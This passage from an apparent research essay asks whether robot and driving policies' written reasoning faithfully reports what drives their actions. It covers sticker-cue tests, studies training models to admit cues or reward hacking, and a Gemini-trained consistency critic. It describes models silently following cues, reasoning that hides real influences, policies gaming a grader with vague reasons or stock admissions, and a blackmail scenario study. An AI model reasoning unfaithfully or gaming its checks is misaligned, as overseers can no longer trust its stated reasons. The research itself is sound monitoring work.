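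When the instruction allows either bin, neither the instruction nor the scene settles which one the robot should use. The reasoning text therefore has more opportunity to affect the choice than in most of Karnik and colleagues' episodes. Finding out whether it does requires editing the reasoning in the same scenes as the sticker test.

The wording of the edits also matters. In scenarios where language models considered blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects. If a handwritten sentence doesn't change how a robot arm moves, the policy may be ignoring that sentence rather than all of its reasoning.

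A policy may also not need text to follow a simple cue. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven language models with simple hints and with complex hints that required reasoning to use. All eleven sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, but they rarely did so with complex hints. The one clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B. Moving towards a sticker requires no such reasoning, so it resembles following a simple hint.

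### The labels may leave no room for the reason

DeepThinkVLA's text for turning on a stove gives the positions of the stove, its knob and the arm, then the immediate goal, then the instruction to turn the knob. ORION describes the scene, lists important objects and gives a driving decision with reasons. Alpamayo writes one sentence that pairs a manoeuvre with its cause. None of these formats calls for a statement that a cue, such as a sticker, influenced the model.

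Training labels that give only sensible reasons probably make such a sentence even less likely. This is an inference from how developers make the labels, and no published study seems to have tested it directly.

*VLADriveBench* offers some indirect evidence that a model may not mention an object it has detected. Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned a car stopped in the next lane 99.3% of the time from more than 20 metres away, but only 71.7% of the time from 10 to 20 metres. ORION, which lists objects in a separate answer, mentioned the car every time at the closer range. The researchers think Alpamayo leaves out objects once they stop being relevant. If so, its silence about an object is weak evidence that it failed to detect that object. But the car was also moving towards the edge of the picture, which might have made it harder to detect.

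The experimenter could test whether the format allows reasons by changing the instruction to "Put the cup in the bin with the sticker", which makes the sticker a legitimate reason. If the policy goes to the correct bin but writes only "move left", its format probably has no place for a reason. If it writes "the left bin has the sticker, so I'll use it", it can recognise the sticker and cite it. If such a policy still doesn't mention the sticker in the original test, it may have learned to give only reasons its labellers would approve of, or its text may be disconnected from its action.

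### Combining the results

The table below applies to one cue in one set of scenes. "Action moved" means that the action shifted in the direction the cue suggests more often, or further, than chance would explain. "Text drives action" means that changing the meaning of the text changes the action to match.

The results in the "Cue admitted" column depend on the grader, and as Young points out, it can be hard to tell whether a suggestion anchored the reasoning that follows it.

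| Action moved | Cue admitted | Text drives action | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The text reports a real influence and may have helped to carry it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The text reports a real influence, but editing the text won't remove it. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The text omits a real influence. The cue may have worked through the text, so its stated reasons may be genuine but incomplete. |
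| Yes | No | No | The text omits a real influence that reached the action another way. Its stated reasons probably didn't produce the action. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The admission is probably a false alarm, although the text does affect the action in other ways. |
| No | Yes | No | The admission is probably a false alarm in a text that doesn't control the action. |
| No | No | Yes | There is no sign of an influence to admit, so silence about this cue is appropriate. |
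| No | No | No | Silence about this cue is appropriate, but the text is a poor guide to why the robot acted. |

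## Can training make a policy's reasoning admit what moved it?

If a policy's reasoning leaves out cues partly because its training labels never mention them, different labels might help. Language models trained this way learned to admit cues far more often. The closest robotics projects didn't teach a policy to name an irrelevant cue. One rewarded a driving policy for reasoning that fitted the scene and the path, and another gave robot arms reasoning about cause and effect.

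### Rewriting the reasoning to name the cue

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions with cues that always pointed to wrong answers. Each cue was either a black square beside an option or a remark that the model had already suggested a certain answer.

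The researchers compared the model's answers with and without the cue. When the cue changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention its influence, Claude 4 Sonnet added a statement of that influence to the reasoning the model had written without the cue, since a cue often distorts the argument. When the cue hadn't changed the answer, the researchers paired the cued question with the unedited cue-free reasoning, so the model also saw examples with no influence to disclose.

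These labels have a firmer basis than most robot reasoning labels because the researchers had first checked that the cue changed the answer. Some are probably still wrong, because the model's output was partly random. An answer could change by chance, and the edited text would then describe an influence that wasn't there.

After fine-tuning, the model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of cues absent from that training 43% of the time, up from 8%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward three models for giving the wrong answer that a cue pointed to: the fine-tuned model, an untreated model, and a model trained with Chua and colleagues' consistency method, which teaches a model to ignore cues. All three learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time.

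| Training before the reward | Silent failures before the reward | Admissions after the reward | Silent failures after the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring cues | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Naming cues | 6% | 94% | 6% |

Silent failures here are counted as a share of all responses to cued questions. Turpin and colleagues think admissions rose so sharply because the fine-tuned model could learn to exploit the cue by reasoning about it openly. The same rise might not happen in a robot policy whose text has little influence on its action, because naming the cue wouldn't help it earn the reward.

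The table also shows that before the reward was introduced, the model trained to ignore cues had the fewest silent failures. If nothing in a robot's training rewards it for following stickers, training it to ignore them may help more than training it to report their influence.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, judged reasoning by whether it helps a reader predict what the model would do without the cue. Their method has four steps:

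1. The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts the answer the first model gave without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, a copy of the original model rewrites the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

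Suppose a robot's text reads "I'd normally use the right bin, but the left one has a sticker, so I'll use that." A reader would predict that the robot would use the right bin if the sticker were gone. If the robot would have used the left bin anyway, that prediction would be wrong. The method therefore discourages false admissions as well as omissions, but it doesn't discourage following the cue.

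To measure both kinds of mistake, Hase and Potts use this score:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

A model that always claims to be influenced gets full marks for the first part and zero for the second, so its score is zero.

Training raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets and by about 35 on MMLU. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of real influences after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting Qwen3-235B with an exact description of how the test worked raised its score by only 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

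Hase and Potts also compared their method with fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning. Their method raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 27 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 5 and produced more false alarms. But the comparison appears to cover only the fine-tuning step, and Turpin and colleagues got their highest admission rate after following fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

The method did little for cues that push a model away from an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues that pull a model toward an answer. If the same is true of robots, it may be harder to train a policy to report that a sticker steered it away from a bin than to report that a sticker drew it to one.

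In another experiment, the researchers left the cue out of the question the model was answering and put it in the question whose answer the simulator had to predict. The model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it, guessing which cue to discuss. They conclude that the method works less well when it isn't clear what needs explaining. Robots are usually in this situation, because any object, colour or shadow in the camera image could matter, and a sentence or two can't cover them all.

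Both methods also depend on knowing whether the cue changed the output. With gpt-oss-120b this is fairly easy, since two answers to the same uncued question disagreed only 4% of the time. Full runs of a robot arm can be far less repeatable, as Abbas and Seraj found, so labels based on a single pair of runs would often be wrong. Replaying saved moments would give more reliable labels.

### Five links between the scene and the path

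Foutter and colleagues trained a driving policy to write reasoning that fits together from start to finish. They first compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. The later version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding the path alone does not reliably improve the reasoning.

Their own policy describes the scene, justifies what it is about to do, states a move such as "yield, lane keeping", and then outputs a path for the next six seconds. Gemini wrote the training text, including the reasons, after the car had acted, as was the case with earlier robot labels. It was given the path the car had driven, but the justification had to explain the driving without mentioning that path.

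The researchers check five links:

- Does the description match the camera image?
- Does the description support the justification?
- Does the stated move follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the stated move?
- Does the path do what the justification describes?

In practice, Gemini is instructed to grade the second link by comparing the justification with the image rather than with the policy's description of the scene, so a justification could pass even if it contradicted that description.

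Grading every attempt with Gemini during training would be slow, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to do it. They used 40,000 records labelled by Gemini, half of which contained deliberate errors, such as a justification taken from a different scene. On 250 new records, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples, so a critic that always answered "consistent" would score 50%. Pinocchio was weakest on the first two links, at 81% and 78%, and strongest on the third, at 94%.

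The reward for each attempt is:

reward = −trajectory error + sum of log P(consistent) over the five links + format score

Trajectory error is the ADE between the policy's path and the human driver's. *P* is the probability Pinocchio gives that a link is consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the middle term is about −0.5. If one drops to 0.01, the term falls to about −5.0, which lowers the reward as much as an extra 4.5 metres of trajectory error would, so four good links can't make up for one bad one. The format score is +1 for a well-formed answer and −10 otherwise.

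The researchers trained the policy on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table compares three versions of the policy. The first was rewarded only for its path. The second was rewarded when a general-purpose model judged its output close to the reference answer, and the third used Pinocchio.

| Measure | Path only | Match to reference | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
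| Image and description consistent | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Second link consistent | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and move consistent | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Move and path consistent | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path consistent | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five consistent | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's advantage comes from the two links that involve the path. The Pinocchio version was worse than the reference-matching version at describing what was in the image, which is also where Pinocchio itself was least accurate. The Pinocchio version's error was about 16 centimetres, or 4%, higher than the path-only version's.

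Gemini wrote the policy's training text, labelled the critic's examples and graded the results, so the gain is in consistency as Gemini grades it. If Gemini misses some kind of mistake, the policy could learn to make it without lowering its score. The grading rules also let a justification pass the last link if it is too vague to make any claim about the car's movement, so a policy could improve its score by writing less specific reasons.

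### Why consistency isn't enough

Foutter and colleagues prove that, under their strictest definition of faithfulness, every link must be consistent. Consistent links don't guarantee faithfulness, though, because the path may still bypass the text.

In the earlier example, a car drifts left because of a billboard, but its stated reason is a truck parked on the right. The truck is there, the reason is sensible and the car moves as stated, so all five links pass. Training on this reward could even worsen results on a biasing-cue test, because a policy that drifts towards billboards would get more reward by giving a visible reason for the drift.

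The "necessary" half of the claim also depends on how strictly one defines faithfulness. If a policy mistakes a shadow for a cyclist, writes "cyclist ahead" and brakes because of it, the first link fails. But the text correctly reports why the car braked, so it would be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. The proof rules out this case by assuming that each stage of a faithful policy follows correctly from the one before.

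One of the other rewards the researchers tried came closer to measuring whether the text matters to the action, because it favoured text that made the policy's own path more likely than text arguing for a different manoeuvre did. With it, only 43.9% of traces passed all five checks, hardly more than with the path-only reward. Since the researchers graded consistency, this doesn't show whether the path had come to depend more on the text.

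### Hazards painted into 66 scenes

The same study used its 66 scenes with added hazards to test whether consistency training helps with rare dangers. Gemini scored the reasoning, the path, and whether both were consistent with each other and with the hazard. Each score was 0, 1 or 2, and only a 2 counted as a success.

The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the following counts:

| Policy | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both fitted the hazard |
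|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Match to reference | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Path only | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the joint result, 7.6% against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, as a 1.6-fold improvement. These percentages correspond to five scenes and three, so the policies would have tied if one scene had gone differently for each.

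The difference in paths, 21 scenes against 10, is harder to explain by chance. But Alpamayo-1.5 had different training and writes its reasoning in a different format, so the critic may not be the cause. The path-only version is a fairer comparison because it started from the same model, and the gap in that comparison is only five scenes.

Even a convincing win would not cover irrelevant cues, because the researchers painted in only hazards that should change how the car drives.

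### Labels about cause and effect

Working with robot arms, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PARC*, first trained π0.5 with two existing kinds of text, embodied chain-of-thought and short descriptions of the current subtask. In both cases, the part of the network that produces movement attended mostly to the images and little to the text. They suspect this is because such text mostly repeats what the policy could already infer from the images and the instruction.

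ARC uses labels that connect an action to its purpose. For a robot told to put a marker in a pot, a label might state that the marker is standing beside the pot, that the gripper must hold the marker before moving it, and that the next step is to approach without knocking it over. The label also states what to avoid and whether the task is finished. Gemini described recordings of successful demonstrations, and GPT-5.5 turned the descriptions into labels for about 1.2 million frames.

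After training on these labels, the movement network attended substantially more to the text, especially to the parts linking the situation, the intended effect and the action. Puthumanaillam and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the action depends on the text. Attention shows where a network draws information from at a given step, but that information may have little effect on the final movement.

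The network's design is another reason for caution, because the internal states that represent the words also draw on the camera images. A sticker could influence the arm through those states without any word referring to it, and that influence would look like attention to the text.

Changing the text and seeing whether the arm's movements change is a better test. With the new labels alone, π0.5's predicted movements changed little when the text conflicted with the scene. The researchers then replaced about 5% of the training texts with ones that contradicted the demonstrated movement, and penalised the policy for staying close to that movement. This teaches the policy not to ignore the text, but the policy can avoid the penalty by moving away from the demonstration without doing what the text says.

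A second policy, Cosmos3-Nano, didn't need this extra training because its movements already changed when the text did. The researchers link this to its larger language component.

ARC raised π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 45.3% on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, and by 82.2 percentage points on reasoning tasks with a real arm. However, a separate model, Qwen3.6-35B by default, wrote both policies' reasoning from the camera images in these tests, because the policies' own language components were less reliable at it. Some of the improvement may come from that model's ability to interpret the task.

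In a biasing-cue test of this arrangement, a sticker could lead the writing model to recommend the left bin, or it could make the arm move left whatever the text recommended. The writing model could in principle report the first influence but not the second, because it has no access to the arm's computation. The experimenter could separate the two influences by showing the sticker to only one model at a time. Timing also matters because the arm keeps moving while new text is being written, so the text in use may describe the scene before the sticker appeared.

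ARC's labels include a place to give the cause of an action, which would help a policy admit what moved it. But the labels explain successful demonstrations using facts that matter to the task, so they are unlikely to contain an example of an irrelevant object attracting the arm.

### Policies that recite the cue

Suppose a developer adds such examples, and every training text that mentions a sticker attributes the robot's choice to it. The policy could learn to write, whenever a sticker is present, that it influenced the choice. The policy would then pass a test that counts only missed admissions, but its text would still not report what happened inside the policy. A supervisor who read the same admission on every run would soon stop taking it seriously.

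The results after reinforcement learning in Turpin and colleagues' study can't by themselves rule out that the models named every cue they saw, whether or not it influenced them. The models followed the cue at least 99% of the time, so naming it every time would almost always have been correct. The study's fine-tuning data reduced this risk by including cues that had no effect, and Hase and Potts's method penalises false claims directly.

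A robot test needs runs in which the cue is present but has no effect. The experimenter could put the same sticker on the left bin and tell the arm to use the right bin, after checking that the sticker doesn't change where the arm goes. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Admits the influence when the sticker changed the choice | Claims an influence when it had no effect | Hase and Potts's score |
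|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| B | 95% | 95% | 22% |

Policy B has the higher admission rate, but its admissions carry no information about whether the sticker mattered.

Both kinds of run should use the same sticker. If the ineffective cue were a different object, a policy could pass by learning to cite stickers and nothing else. Changing the instruction leaves a similar problem, because the policy could learn to cite the sticker whenever the instruction allows either bin. The experimenter should therefore include saved moments in which the instruction allows either bin but the arm picks the same one with and without the sticker.

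Using stickers of different strengths would make the test harder to pass with a memorized answer. If a large sticker shifts the arm's choice by 30 percentage points, a small one by 10 and a faint one by none, accurate reasoning should cite the sticker less often in roughly the same order. A policy that has only learned to mention stickers would cite any sticker it could detect, even one that had no effect on its choice.
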